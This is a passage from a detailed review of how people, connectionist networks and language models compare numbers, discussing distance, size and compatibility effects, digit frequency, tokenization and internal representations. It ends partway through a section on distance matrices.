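The totals alone do not produce the size effect, because the gap between them is 8 both for 2 and 1 (108 and 100) and for 9 and 8. The effect appears when the totals pass through the model's S-shaped curve (the hyperbolic tangent), which flattens high totals. The totals for 9 and 8 are much higher, so their gap shrinks more. If a total of 200 counts as an input of 1 to the curve, the gap shrinks to 0.031 for 2 and 1 and to 0.004 for 9 and 8. This supports Zorzi and Butterworth's claim that the compression comes from the decision process.

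The code still contributes, because a thermometer code switches on more units for larger numbers, which pushes both totals towards the flat part of the curve. If every number produced the same amount of activity, the squashing function would affect large and small numbers alike.

Whether a thermometer code is uncompressed is also debatable, because the answer depends on how similarity is measured. Zorzi and Butterworth point out that 8 and 9 share eight active units while 1 and 2 share only one, and that the cosine of the angle between two codes captures this. The cosine is 1 for codes that point in the same direction and 0 for codes with no active units in common. For two numbers m and n, with m the smaller, it equals √(m/n), which is 0.71 for 1 and 2 and 0.94 for 8 and 9. By this measure the code looks compressed, because similarity depends only on the ratio of the numbers, as in an analogue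 code. But the straight-line distance between the codes is √(n − m), which is 1 for both pairs, so by that measure the code looks evenly spaced.

### The weights

A distance effect can also arise when the codes don't overlap at all. Suppose each digit has its own unit on the left and another on the right, and only one unit is active on each side. We can train this network on the same 72 pairs with the same Hebbian rule. When 7 is on the left, it is the larger number in six pairs and the smaller in two, so its unit gets a weight of 6 to "left is larger" and 2 to "right is larger". In general, digit n gets a weight of n − 1 to the response on its own side and 9 − n to the other. (The six-weight network needed one pair of opposite weights to serve all numbers, but here each digit has its own.) For a left digit L and a right digit R, the totals are

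left response: (L − 1) + (9 − R) = 8 + (L − R)

right response: (R − 1) + (9 − L) = 8 − (L − R).

For 5 and 6 the totals are 7 and 9, and for 1 and 9 they are 0 and 16. If each response unit adds its total on every cycle until one of them reaches 144, the network takes 16 cycles to choose 6 over 5 and 9 cycles to choose 9 over 1. This is a distance effect, even though the code for 5 is as different from the code for 6 as from the code for 9. The effect comes from the weights, which record how often each digit was the larger one. There is no size effect, because 1 and 2 give the same totals as 8 and 9.

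Tom Verguts, Wim Fias and Michaël Stevens built a fuller model along these lines in 2005. Each numeral activates its own unit on an internal number line of 15 units and, more weakly, the units nearby. Activity falls to 37% one step away, 14% at two steps and 5% at three. This is a place code with an evenly spaced scale and the same width for every number. The weights from the number lines to the responses started out random, and error correction adjusted them over 30,000 trials. Small numbers came up more often than large ones, as they do in everyday life. The frequency of i fell roughly as exp(−0.2i), so 1 appeared about five times as often as 9.

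After training, the weights from the left number line to "left is larger" rose with the number but flattened out, so the step from 1 to 2 was larger than the step from 6 to 7. The rise produces the distance effect, as in the small example. The flattening produces the size effect, because 7 and 8 have nearly the same weights while 1 and 2 do not. Across digit pairs, the model's response times correlated at .99 with human ones. When Verguts, Fias and Stevens made all the numbers equally frequent, the weights rose in a straight line, and the distance effect remained but the size effect disappeared. The weights followed the same pattern whether or not activity spread to neighbouring units, so neither effect needed the overlap in the code.

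Counting helps to explain why frequency flattens the weights. If small numbers are common, a 7 mostly meets smaller numbers and usually wins, so an 8 can't do much better. With frequencies of exp(−0.2i) for the digits 1 to 9, a 2 is the larger number in 26% of its comparisons and a 3 in 46%. An 8 is the larger in 95% and a 9 in 100%. One step is worth about 20 percentage points near the bottom of the range and 5 at the top. (Number frequency may also affect the internal states of language models.)

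The same model also learned to name numbers and to judge whether they were odd or even. For naming, each unit on the number line has to activate its own word, and a unit for 9 can do this as well as a unit for 2. The model learned the small numbers first, but by the end of training all the naming weights were equal. For parity, all the even numbers ended up with equal weights to "even". So the model has no size effect in either task, and people don't show one either for numbers this small. This is a good argument against the code being the source of the size effect, because if large numbers had blurrier or more crowded codes, they should be harder in every task that uses those codes.

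### Numbers as nodes

Krajcsi and colleagues go further and drop the internal scale for numerals. They call the network of digit nodes the discrete semantic system, and in it frequency and associations with "small" and "large" replace the scale. They still think an analogue system handles dots, and that infants and animals rely on it.

They also suggest that the activity spreading from 5 to 4 and 6 in the place-code model can be read as activation passing between related concepts, rather than as imprecision on a scale. The equations are the same either way, so the model's fit to human data can't show whether its number line is analogue or discrete.

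### Changing how often symbols appear

If the size effect comes from frequency, it should disappear when all the symbols are equally common. Familiar digits can't test this, because people have seen some of them more often than others throughout their lives. Krajcsi and colleagues therefore taught students nine unfamiliar characters for the numbers 1 to 9, until they made errors on fewer than 5% of trials. Two groups then chose the larger of two characters. One group saw every character equally often, and the other saw the character for 1 ten times as often as the one for 9. A third group saw every character equally often but chose the smaller number. This group served as a check, because people asked for the larger number tend to respond faster to large numbers, which could have hidden a size effect.

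All groups showed a distance effect. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the size effect, measured as the change when the sum of the two numbers rises by one. The first row is from the experiment with familiar digits.

| Group | People | Response time (ms) | Errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits | 18 | 4.8 to 9.1 | 0.30 to 0.59 |
| New symbols, equal frequency | 14 | −26.6 to 13.9 | −0.15 to 0.06 |
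| New symbols, small numbers common | 13 | 28.4 to 50.2 | 0.20 to 0.68 |
| New symbols, equal frequency, choose smaller | 14 | −25.0 to 26.2 | −0.18 to 0.15 |

For new symbols with equal frequency, the response times are inconclusive because their intervals are wide enough to include a size effect as large as the one for familiar digits. The errors are better evidence, since the intervals for the two equal-frequency groups lie entirely below the interval for familiar digits. The first two groups with new symbols also differ clearly on both measures. Together these results make it hard to see the size effect as a fixed property of the code for each number.

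These results don't show how frequency produces the size effect, though. Krajcsi and colleagues suggest that people process frequent symbols faster, but frequency also changes how strongly each symbol is associated with being the larger one. When small numbers were common, the symbol for 2 was the larger one in 38% of its comparisons and the symbol for 8 in 97%. Weights that follow these percentages would differ less between large numbers than between small ones, which would produce a size effect even if frequency didn't affect how quickly people recognise a symbol.

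A defender of the analogue view could reply that the students learned the characters as an arbitrary list from first to ninth, not as numbers. Krajcsi and colleagues checked this with priming, in which one stimulus affects the response to the next. If the new symbol for 4 is connected to the number 4, it should speed up responses to a following 5 more than to a following 9. The effect was not statistically significant in either group they tested. It became significant only when they pooled the two groups with three unpublished experiments, which gave an interval of 6.7 to 34.3 milliseconds. The check therefore gives their reading only weak support.

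### Leaving out the middle numbers

Ordinary digits also make it hard to tell whether the distance effect depends on a number's value or on its association with "larger", because 9 has both the highest value and the strongest association. Krajcsi and Kojouharova separated the two by teaching students new symbols for only 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. When every pair is equally common, the symbols for these numbers are the larger of the pair in 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of their comparisons, respectively. Comparing 3 and 7 should therefore be easy if the effect depends on value, because they are four apart, but about as hard as comparing 2 and 3 if it depends on association, because both pairs differ by 20 percentage points.

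The researchers ran this experiment twice and then ran a similar one with familiar digits. The table shows how much of the variance across pairs each account explains when the effect of distance is logarithmic. The researchers left out pairs containing 9, which people answered unusually quickly.

| Experiment | People | Errors: value | Errors: association | Times: value | Times: association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
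| New symbols | 19 | .714 | .821 | .457 | .817 |
| New symbols, repeated | 32 | .862 | .724 | .517 | .713 |
| Familiar digits | 20 | .634 | .825 | .749 | .917 |

Response times favoured association in all three experiments. Errors were mixed, and in the repeat they favoured value. Across the three experiments, association was the better fit to response times for about 77% of participants, but to errors for only 46% (interval 17.5% to 74.2%). Krajcsi and Kojouharova give more weight to response times because response times are more sensitive. That is reasonable, but low sensitivity can't easily explain a significant result in the opposite direction, and value may also play some part.

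The result with familiar digits seems the most important. Students might have treated the six new symbols as the numbers 1 to 6, which would make the symbols for 3 and 7 neighbours on an analogue scale too, but they are much less likely to have forgotten what the digit 7 means. If their distance effect with digits still followed the comparisons in the experiment, at least part of it must come from connections that people can adjust quickly to suit the task.

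### Comparison and priming

Priming shows the code more directly, because overlapping codes should make a number easier to process after a similar one. Van Opstal, Gevers and colleagues (2008) tested comparison and priming with numbers and letters. Numbers produced a distance effect in both, but letters produced one only in comparison, when people judged whether one letter came before or after another in the alphabet. They conclude that a distance effect in comparison does not imply overlapping codes, and they interpret the result with the model of Verguts, Fias and Stevens.

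This conclusion doesn't rule out overlapping codes elsewhere. von Hecker and Klauer (2021), in *Are Rank Orders Mentally Represented by Spatial Arrays?*, point out that weights rising steadily from small to large numbers explain comparison but give no prediction about priming, whereas overlap explains priming well. They therefore think it's still possible that people represent order spatially, although they accept that a distance effect alone can't establish this. Numbers could well have overlapping codes that matter for priming but hardly matter for comparison, as in the place-code model.

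The shape of the priming effect is also evidence about the code. *Implicit Processing of Numerical Order* describes an experiment by Roggeman and colleagues (2007) in which people named quantities from 1 to 5. After a digit, people responded faster the closer the next number was, in either direction. After a set of dots, they responded faster to every number up to and including the number of dots. A place code predicts the first pattern, and a thermometer code predicts the second because its code for 4 contains the codes for 1, 2 and 3. If this interpretation is right, Zorzi and Butterworth's thermometer code suits dots better than it suits the numerals in their simulation.

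A later test compared individuals. If a single noisy scale produces both effects, someone with a less precise scale should differ from others on both. Krajcsi and Szűcs (2022), in *Symbolic number comparison and number priming do not rely on the same mechanism*, note that earlier studies had found no correlation between the two effects, but that priming effects are so noisy that a real correlation could have gone unseen. They therefore had 84 students complete 2,240 comparison trials and 13,440 priming trials over five sessions. The students worked online, which should not matter much, since Kochari (2019), in *Conducting Web-Based Experiments for Numerical Cognition Research*, reproduced laboratory distance and priming effects online.

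Noisy measurements make even a perfect correlation look weaker. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tasks' reliabilities (how consistently each task measures a person). Close numbers slow comparison but speed up priming, so the correlation should be negative. For errors, the reliabilities were .868 and .738, so a perfect negative correlation should appear as about −.80. For response times, it should appear as −.78. The observed correlations were much weaker, at −.31 for errors and −.19 for response times.

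The test rules out the simplest analogue account, in which people differ only in the precision of their scale. It is weaker evidence against a version in which people also differ in how cautiously they respond or how they settle close decisions, since these differences would lower the correlation even if the two effects shared a scale. The correlation for errors was also reliably different from zero, so the two effects may have something in common.

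Brain imaging adds little so far. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (*Different Neural Mechanisms for the Comparison and Priming Distance Effects*, 2016) scanned 24 people and found a distance effect for comparison in the right parietal cortex but not in the left, though a direct test of the difference between the two sides was not significant. Krajcsi and Szűcs add that the comparison task required people to choose between responses and the priming task did not, which alone could have caused differences in brain activity.

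### From dots to numerals

If a network represents numerals with an analogue code it already uses for quantities, then once it has learned to compare dots, it should be able to apply this to numerals after learning which numeral goes with which quantity. Strock, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Symbolic numerical generalization through representational alignment* (2025), using a network modelled on the part of the visual system that handles quantity. The network first learned to compare images of 1 to 9 dots. It then learned to link handwritten numerals to dots, either by comparing a numeral with a set of dots or by giving the same label to a numeral and the matching set of dots while continuing to practise comparing dots.

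Neither version had been trained to compare two numerals at this point. The network that had compared numerals with dots got 82% of pairs of numerals right. The one that had learned shared labels got 59%, where guessing gives 50%, although it was 88% accurate at labelling. Learning to give a 7 and a set of seven dots the same label was evidently not enough for the network to apply its skill with dots to numerals.

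Strock and colleagues attribute the difference to alignment, meaning that the internal states for numerals came to lie in the same order and place as those for dots. They measured each state's position along the main direction in which the states varied with number. The correlation between numeral and dot positions rose from .25 to .94 after the network had compared numerals with dots, but was only .47 after training with shared labels.

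The weights could also explain the transfer, without a shared code for dots and numerals. Comparing a 7 with dots trains the network's "left is larger" and "right is larger" outputs on the numeral 7. If numerals appeared on both sides, the network could learn how strongly each numeral favours each response, and those weights would also work for comparing two numerals, as in the example with one unit per digit. Learning labels trains a separate set of outputs, so it doesn't train the comparison outputs on numerals.

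The last stage of the experiment also fits this explanation. When Strock and colleagues trained both networks to compare numerals, the correlation in the network with shared labels rose from .47 to .92. Practice at comparison therefore seems able to produce alignment without direct comparisons between numerals and dots. Because the experiment varied the training and only measured the alignment, it can't show whether alignment caused the transfer or was another result of learning to compare.

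## What can errors across pairs of numbers rule out?

A distance effect can arise in the code, the weights or the decision stage, so finding one in a network rules out few explanations. An error profile, which is the pattern of errors, response times or confidence across all the pairs tested, can rule out more. Explanations that predict similar results for most pairs can differ sharply in their predictions for a few, so results on well-chosen pairs can eliminate some of them.

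### What each account predicts

Suppose a network holds each number n as a value that varies from trial to trial around n, with a standard deviation of w × n, where w is the Weber fraction. When the network compares n₁ and n₂, the difference between the two values averages n₁ − n₂. Its standard deviation is w√(n₁² + n₂²), because the variances of independent errors add up. The network chooses wrongly when the noise reverses the sign of the difference, so

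P(error) = Φ(−|n₁ − n₂| / (w√(n₁² + n₂²))).

Krajcsi and colleagues fitted this formula to students' errors, but wrote it with the ratio of the two numbers instead of the numbers themselves. If w = 0.2, the noise in the difference between 2 and 3 is 0.2 × √13, or about 0.72. The difference is 1, so the network errs on about 8% of trials. The numbers 8 and 9 also differ by 1, but the noise is 2.41, so the error rate is 34%. For 2 and 9, the difference is 7 and the noise is 1.84, so the network almost never errs.

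Other accounts make different predictions. A network might subtract the numbers exactly and then add the same amount of noise on every trial, in which case its errors would depend only on the numerical distance between them. It might instead compare digits separately, or confuse numbers that look alike as strings of characters. The usual measure of string similarity is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other.

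The table uses w = 0.2 for the magnitude code and noise with a standard deviation of 10 for the difference. For string similarity, it gives the Levenshtein distance, and pairs separated by fewer edits should be harder to compare.

| Pair | Exact rule | Noisy difference | Noisy magnitude code | Digit by digit | String similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 and 43 | 0% | 42% | 43% | tens tie, units decide | 1 edit |
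| 49 and 51 | 0% | 42% | 44% | tens decide, units conflict | 2 edits |
| 42 and 57 | 0% | 7% | 14% | tens decide, units agree | 2 edits |
| 47 and 62 | 0% | 7% | 17% | tens decide, units conflict | 2 edits |
| 99 and 100 | 0% | 46% | 49% | length decides | 3 edits |

The difference is largest for 99 and 100. A network with a magnitude code this noisy would do little better than guessing, but one that used length or string similarity would compare them easily.

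The numbers in each of the first two pairs differ by 2, but only 49 and 51 cross a decade. Under both noisy codes, the two pairs are almost equally hard. String similarity makes 41 and 43 the harder pair, and so does a left-to-right digit rule, because the tens digits match and it has to go on to the units. A network that compares both positions at once might instead make more errors on 49 and 51, because the smaller number has the larger units digit.

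Some of these contrasts are too small to be useful. For example, the magnitude code predicts an error rate of 14% when comparing 42 with 57 and 17% when comparing 47 with 62. An experimenter would need about 4,000 trials of each pair to distinguish these rates reliably. It's better to look for pairs on which two accounts predict opposite results.

### Separating distance from ratio

Single digits are a poor choice for separating the effects of distance and ratio. Shultz and colleagues calculated that across the 36 pairs of different digits from 1 to 9, distance correlates at −.84 with the ratio of the smaller digit to the larger. Pairs that are far apart nearly always have a small ratio too, so a study that uses all the pairs and reports a distance effect may have found a ratio effect, or the reverse.

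Choosing pairs with the same ratio but different distances avoids this problem. For example, the pairs 2 and 3, 4 and 6, and 6 and 9 have distances of 1, 2 and 3. A magnitude code with w = 0.2 gives an error rate of 8% on all three. If the network instead computes a difference with a fixed noise of 1, its error rate falls from 16% to 2% to 0.1% as the distance grows.

Opposite predictions make the two models even easier to tell apart. A network that uses a magnitude code should make more errors comparing 6 and 9 than comparing 1 and 2 (8% against 1%), while one that uses a noisy difference should make far fewer (0.1% against 16%).

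Larger numbers offer more pairs to choose from, but their digits can also affect the comparison. The pairs (20, 30) and (200, 300) have the same ratio and differ tenfold in distance, but they also share leading digits, so a digit rule would treat them alike too. The pairs (24, 36) and (38, 57) avoid this problem. Both have a ratio of 1.5, but the larger number has the larger units digit only in (24, 36).

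Distance, ratio and size are not independent, which limits what matching can achieve. A pair's distance and ratio together determine both numbers. For example, only 10 and 15 are 5 apart with a ratio of 1.5. No experiment can therefore vary a pair's ratio while keeping both its distance and its size constant. Researchers can only ask which formula best fits the whole profile.

### Different codes with similar profiles

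Even a good fit may not show which code a network uses. In *Number Representations and their Development*, Lewis and Varma (2010) built four kinds of network that compare digits. Two kinds used a thermometer code, and two gave each digit its own unit with no overlap. For each code, one kind trained on all digits equally often and the other trained on small digits more often, to match how often people encounter them. They trained ten copies of each kind and measured how well the Welford function, which describes human comparison times, fit the number of cycles each network took to produce an answer.

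| Code | Digits equally common | Small digits more common |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer code | .43 | .73 |
| One unit per digit | .46 | .78 |

Changing the code changed the share of variance explained by .03 to .05, while changing the frequencies changed it by about .3. All four kinds of network showed a distance effect. A human-like profile in such a network is therefore better evidence of what it trained on than of how it codes numbers.

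Lewis and Varma also compared the errors of one kind of network, at five points in training, with those of five age groups from kindergarten to adulthood. They chose the five points to bring the networks' error rates into line with the human ones, so the resulting correlation of .97 is less impressive than it sounds. The distance effect was a better test. It is steepest in young children, but it was not steepest early in the networks' training.

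### Whole numbers or separate digits?

Two-digit numbers allow tests that single digits do not. If people convert 47 into one magnitude, its units digit should affect the comparison only by changing the size of the whole number. If they compare digits strictly from left to right, the units digits should not matter when the tens digits differ.

In *Is Numerical Comparison Digital?*, Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler (1990) asked 35 people to judge whether numbers from 11 to 99 were larger or smaller than 55. Errors rose from 0.2% for the most distant numbers to 6.8% for numbers in the fifties, and response times fell with the logarithm of the distance. Outside the fifties, each step in the units digit changed the response time by about 2.6 milliseconds, close to the 3.0 expected from a smooth curve. The units digit affected response times even when the tens digit was enough to decide the answer,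 which is strong evidence against a strict left-to-right rule in this task.

The curve also had a break between 49 and 50. Responses to 50 were 84 milliseconds slower than responses to 49, while neighbouring steps averaged 13 milliseconds. The break disappeared when people compared numbers with 65 and returned when they compared them with 66. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that a repeated digit, as in 55 or 66, makes people treat numbers beginning with that digit differently. They think the break arises when people read the numeral, before they begin comparing.

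They also considered a rival explanation, the interference model, in which people compare the tens and the units at the same time, and the units help or hinder the decision if their comparison finishes first. People should then compare 33 with 55 faster than 37 with 55, because both digits of 33 are smaller than 5, while the 7 in 37 is larger. The model explained 91.7% of the variance in response times, against 82.8% for the logarithm of distance, but it has five adjustable parameters and the logarithmic curve has two.

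Comparing every number with 55 makes these explanations hard to separate. Among the sixties, a larger units digit puts a number further from 55 and is also more likely to exceed 5. Below the fifties, a smaller units digit puts a number further from 55 and is also more likely to be less than 5. Distance from 55 and agreement between the tens and units comparisons rise together within each decade, so either could produce the effect of the units digit.

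Dehaene and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which one digit sometimes appeared 50 milliseconds before the other. If the units digit interferes because people finish processing it first, a head start should increase its influence. Under the interference model, its effect should have been about three times as large when the units came first as when the tens came first. The observed effects were 3.7 and 2.9 milliseconds per unit, which did not differ significantly. They concluded that people combine the digits into one magnitude before comparing.

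This is good evidence against that model but weaker evidence against separate comparison in general, because people might start comparing the digits only when both are visible. Dehaene and colleagues themselves found that people tended to wait for the units even when the tens were enough to decide.

### The compatibility effect

Nuerk, Weger and Willmes (2001), in *Decade breaks in the mental number line?*, separated the distance between two numbers from the agreement between their digits. People chose the larger of two numbers, both of which changed from trial to trial. A pair is compatible if the number with the larger tens digit also has the larger units digit, as in 52 and 67, and incompatible if it has the smaller units digit, as in 47 and 62. Both pairs are 15 apart. Incompatible pairs were consistently harder, even after Nuerk and colleagues controlled for distance and size. A control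 experiment showed that the way the numbers appeared on screen was not the cause.

With a magnitude code of w = 0.2, the compatible example pair, 67 and 52, should be slightly harder than the incompatible pair, 62 and 47. The ratio is 1.29 for the compatible pair and 1.32 for the incompatible one, which gives error rates of about 19% and 17%.

Using only the tens should also make the compatible pair harder, because its tens are closer together. When both pairs are 15 apart, the compatible pair's tens differ by one and its units add five, while the incompatible pair's tens differ by two and its units take five away. People instead find the incompatible pair harder, which neither a single magnitude nor the tens alone can explain.

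Later papers often illustrate the effect with 42 and 57 as the compatible pair. This pair is less informative because its ratio is 1.36, so a magnitude code would also make it easier than 47 and 62. The experiments did not depend on this example. *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines* notes that the experiments matched the two types of pair on both distance and logarithmic distance.

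The compatibility effect has held up. In *Two-Digit Number Processing Is Decomposed and Not Analog*, Sumalvico and Nuerk combined 63 studies from 25 years. In the 56 experiments that allowed the calculation, the effect had an average η² of .37, where η² measures the share of variance an effect explains. That is large, but the results varied a great deal between studies.

Some of this variation comes from the choice of pairs. *Length is not all that matters* describes an experiment in which 20%, 50% or 70% of the pairs had the same tens digit, like 53 and 58. The compatibility effect on the other pairs was larger when more pairs shared a tens digit. *Cognitive control in number processing* offers the sensible explanation that people pay more attention to the units when the units often decide the answer. An error profile can thus depend on the whole test, and two studies with different mixtures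 of pairs may get different results for the same pair.

The compatibility effect rules out a single whole-number magnitude as the full explanation of these results, but people could still use such a magnitude alongside the digits. Moeller, Huber and colleagues (2011), in *Two-digit number processing*, compared three networks trained on two-digit numbers: one with whole-number magnitudes, one with separate tens and units, and one with both. The network with separate tens and units best accounted for the human effects once they considered simplicity. Adding a whole-number magnitude did not improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity, but this does not show that people have no such magnitude.

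In *A General Model Framework for Multisymbol Number Comparison*, Huber, Nuerk and colleagues (2016) extended this approach to three-digit numbers, negative numbers and decimals. Their network represents each symbol separately and weights it by its importance to the task, which helps explain why a test full of same-decade pairs would increase the influence of the units. The model reproduced most of the standard effects and the tendency to give too much weight to the leftmost digit of a price. Shultz and colleagues count at least 15 effects that a complete model of number comparison would have to explain, and say this model comes close to covering them all.

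That breadth is an advantage over the six-weight network, which has no separate units digit to cause interference. But Huber and colleagues built separate digits into their model, so it shows that they are enough to produce the human profile, not whether a network that learns its own code would develop them.

### The length of a number

100 has more digits than 99, so people could tell that it is larger without comparing any digits. Neumann and Pinhas, in *Early neurophysiological signatures of multi-digit number length encoding*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people compared numbers made of one repeated digit with 555. Scribbled lines on either side kept the total width constant, but longer numbers still evoked a stronger response within about 120 to 150 milliseconds, so people evidently register the number of digits very early.

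*Decimal fraction representations are not distinct from natural number representations* describes a network that predicts faster comparison when two whole numbers differ in length, even if their distance and size match those of an equal-length pair. Length can also mislead researchers, because a test that draws numbers at random from 1 to 9,999 will contain many pairs of different lengths. A network could do well on those pairs by using length alone, without representing how big either number is.

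### Early tests of language models

Shah, Marupudi and colleagues applied these methods to language models in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (2023). According to *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026), their work showed that the distance, size and ratio effects appear in models' non-contextual embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token before the model processes the surrounding text. Similar embeddings for 8 and 9 are evidence about the code a model starts with, but they don't show that the model confuses the two when asked which is larger.

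Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, tested the answers themselves, using a version of GPT-3. When they asked it directly to compare two numbers from one to nine, its confidence in the right answer was too high for any effect of distance to appear. They made the task harder by first assigning the numbers to x and y and then asking whether x was less or greater than y. Across 120 wordings for each pair, confidence in the right answer rose with the distance between the numbers.

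Other results fit the human pattern less well. When Shaki and colleagues added the word "hundred" to the numbers, GPT-3's confidence increased. One hundred and two hundred have the same ratio as one and two, so a code that depended only on ratio should have produced no change. However, the extra word may simply have made it clearer that the question was about quantity. GPT-3 also showed no distance effect for letters of the alphabet, although people do, and it showed a reversed effect for months.

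GPT-3 is now far out of date, and the problem of certainty is worse with current models because they rarely make mistakes on ordinary numerals. A perfect score limits how noisy a magnitude code can be but doesn't rule one out, and the limit depends on the pairs tested. If a network makes no errors in 1,000 independent trials with 8 and 9, its true error rate is probably below 0.3%, so w is below about 0.03. With 1,000 pairs of consecutive numbers between 1,000 and 2,000, the same score would put w below about 0.00016. A magnitude code that precise would, for most purposes, hardly differ from an exact rule.

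Making the question harder brings errors back, but they may have other causes. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) asked models to compare quantities in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 75% accurate when the larger quantity exceeded the smaller by 5%, and 89% accurate when it was three times as large. Cacioli estimated the model's Weber fraction at 0.20, which is within the human range.

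The error formula with w = 0.2 predicts a much steeper rise, from 57% to almost 100%. Llama was more accurate than the formula predicts on close pairs and less accurate on distant ones. A single noisy scale does not explain its errors when one quantity was three times the other. Those errors probably came from misreading an expression or the question.

### Numbers as strings

Language models learn about numbers from text, where 911 may be a quantity or a telephone number. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tested how well two measures predicted the ratings, the Levenshtein distance and a numerical distance that, apart from a small adjustment for zero, equals one minus the ratio of the smaller number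 to the larger.

On average, numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variance in the ratings, and Levenshtein distance alone explained about 21%. Together they explained 73%, so string similarity added about 12 percentage points to what numerical distance explained. The plain difference between the numbers did worse than the ratio-based measure.

The question is ambiguous, since 100 and 200 are similar as strings. Marjieh and colleagues therefore used programming notation to mark the numbers as integers or as strings. The share that Levenshtein distance alone explained fell to about 16% when the numbers were marked as integers and rose to 31% when they were marked as strings. Context changed how much the digits mattered, but the models did not ignore them even when the prompt identified the numbers as integers.

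Writing the numbers in base 4 increased the influence of string similarity. For GPT-4o, Levenshtein distance then explained 43% of the variance and numerical distance 30%. This could mean that the model relies on a number's written form when its estimate of the number's size is less certain.

Similarity ratings can't be marked right or wrong, so Marjieh and colleagues also devised a test with correct answers. In one item, the model must choose which of two test tubes has a chemical concentration closer to 785 parts per million, one at 685 or one at 791. The numerically closer one is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785. Every item in the test had this conflict between numerical closeness and string similarity.

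| Model | Errors, three digits | Errors, five digits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

These are averages over both orders of the two tubes. GPT-4o's ratings showed a substantial effect of string similarity, yet string similarity almost never determined its answers here. Finding this effect in a model's judgments is thus a poor guide to how often it will cause mistakes. The models also had to choose the closer number, not the larger one, so the smaller models' errors don't show that they would rank 685 and 791 wrongly. All these models date from 2024, and Marjieh and colleagues expect that models that reason before answering may behave differently.

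Embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for purposes such as search, seem to rely more heavily on strings. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that the similarity of embeddings was more strongly associated with string similarity than with true numerical closeness, including in recent large models. Comparing quantities with units may involve further shortcuts, which *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examines.

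### Position bias and tokens

A preference for one position can hide a model's ability to compare numbers. If a model always picks option A, and the larger number in each pair is equally often A and B, its average error rate is 50% for every pair. This flat profile looks like a complete inability to compare numbers. Splitting the results by position reveals the preference, because the error rate is 0% when the larger number is A and 100% when it is B.

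Cacioli found something like this in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 50.0% on pairs of ordinary numerals while Llama scored 99.9%. He attributes the result to position bias and argues that Mistral cannot use magnitude to compare numbers, since both models received the same format. But in another of his experiments with ordinary numerals, the two models scored 97.6% and 99.4%. Mistral could evidently compare numerals under some conditions, so the 50.0% is better evidence of how it handled that set of questions than of how well it understands numbers.

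A milder bias is harder to spot. Suppose a network has a magnitude code with w = 0.2 and a preference for the first number equal to one standard deviation of the noise. It compares 8 and 9 correctly 92% of the time when 9 comes first, but only 28% when 9 comes second. The average is 60%, although it would be 66% without the bias, so fitting the formula to the average would make the code look noisier than it is. The researcher can recover the correct value of w by converting each percentage to standard deviations before averaging. This requires both orders of every pair, as for the six-weight network.

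How a model splits text into tokens determines which digits it can compare. In Cacioli's study, Llama received 25 of the 26 test numbers as single tokens, while Mistral received every number as separate digits. The numbers 47 and 62 therefore differ at two positions in Mistral's input, but each is a single symbol in Llama's, so any effect of the units digit on Llama has to come from something it learned about those symbols.

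Marjieh and colleagues chose numbers up to 999 because, they report, all their models treat each one as a single token. If so, the influence of string similarity is more surprising, because the models had no digits in front of them to compare. They must have learned how each number is spelled. (The control may not hold for every model, since one of the six, Mixtral, comes from the same company as Mistral.)

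In models like Llama, a fourth digit can add a second token, so 999 may be one token and 1000 two. A sudden change in accuracy at 1000 could therefore reflect the number of tokens, and a researcher could easily mistake it for an effect of size or digit count.

### What can replace response time?

Most of the human evidence is response times, because adults make few errors with numerals. A language model does the same amount of computation for each token it produces, however hard the question. As Shaki and colleagues point out, the model's response time depends on the length of the prompt, not its content.

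Shultz and colleagues solved this problem by adding a decision stage and counting its cycles. The count resembles a response time, but it depends entirely on the gap between the network's two outputs, so it adds no evidence independent of the network's confidence. Shaki and colleagues measured confidence directly by dividing the probability of the right answer by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

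Confidence also has a ceiling, but converting probabilities to log odds can make differences near it easier to see. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999999 look almost identical, while the natural logarithms of their odds are 9.2 and 13.8. A researcher with access to precise probabilities could therefore find a distance effect in a model that never makes a mistake. The effect would show that the model's output is graded, but not that its comparison is unreliable, because the exact difference rule also produces confidence that rises with distance.

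Cacioli tried to use uncertainty to tell approximate from exact processing. He measured entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one answer and rises as the probability spreads out. He treated entropy above 0.20 as a sign of approximate processing. Llama had an entropy of 0.29 and showed a ratio effect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an entropy of only 0.08, which should indicate nearly exact processing, but it showed a stronger ratio effect than Llama. Low uncertainty is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has used an exact rule.

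Models that write out their reasoning do take a variable number of steps, so the length of that reasoning is another possible substitute. Researchers would need to choose pairs with the same care, because close numbers often share leading digits, and a model that writes out the digit rule also takes more steps for such pairs.

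## What does the geometry of internal states show?

Current language models make so few mistakes on ordinary numerals that their answers reveal little about how they compare numbers. If a model's weights are public, though, researchers can record its internal state for each number. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each state is a list of 4,096 activities, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. The geometry of the states is the arrangement of these points, including whether they lie in numerical order along a line and whether the gaps between them shrink as the numbers get larger.

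### Probes and distance matrices

A linear probe multiplies each activity by a weight and adds the results to estimate some quantity, such as the logarithm of the number. The researcher fits the weights on some numbers and tests the probe on others. The usual score is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the estimates explain. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the states vary most, without using the true values. The researcher then checks whether the numbers lie in order along that direction.

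A distance matrix lists the distance between every pair of states. Researchers can compare these distances with the ones a hypothesis predicts. The table shows the predictions for 1, 2, 10 and 20, using base-10 logarithms.

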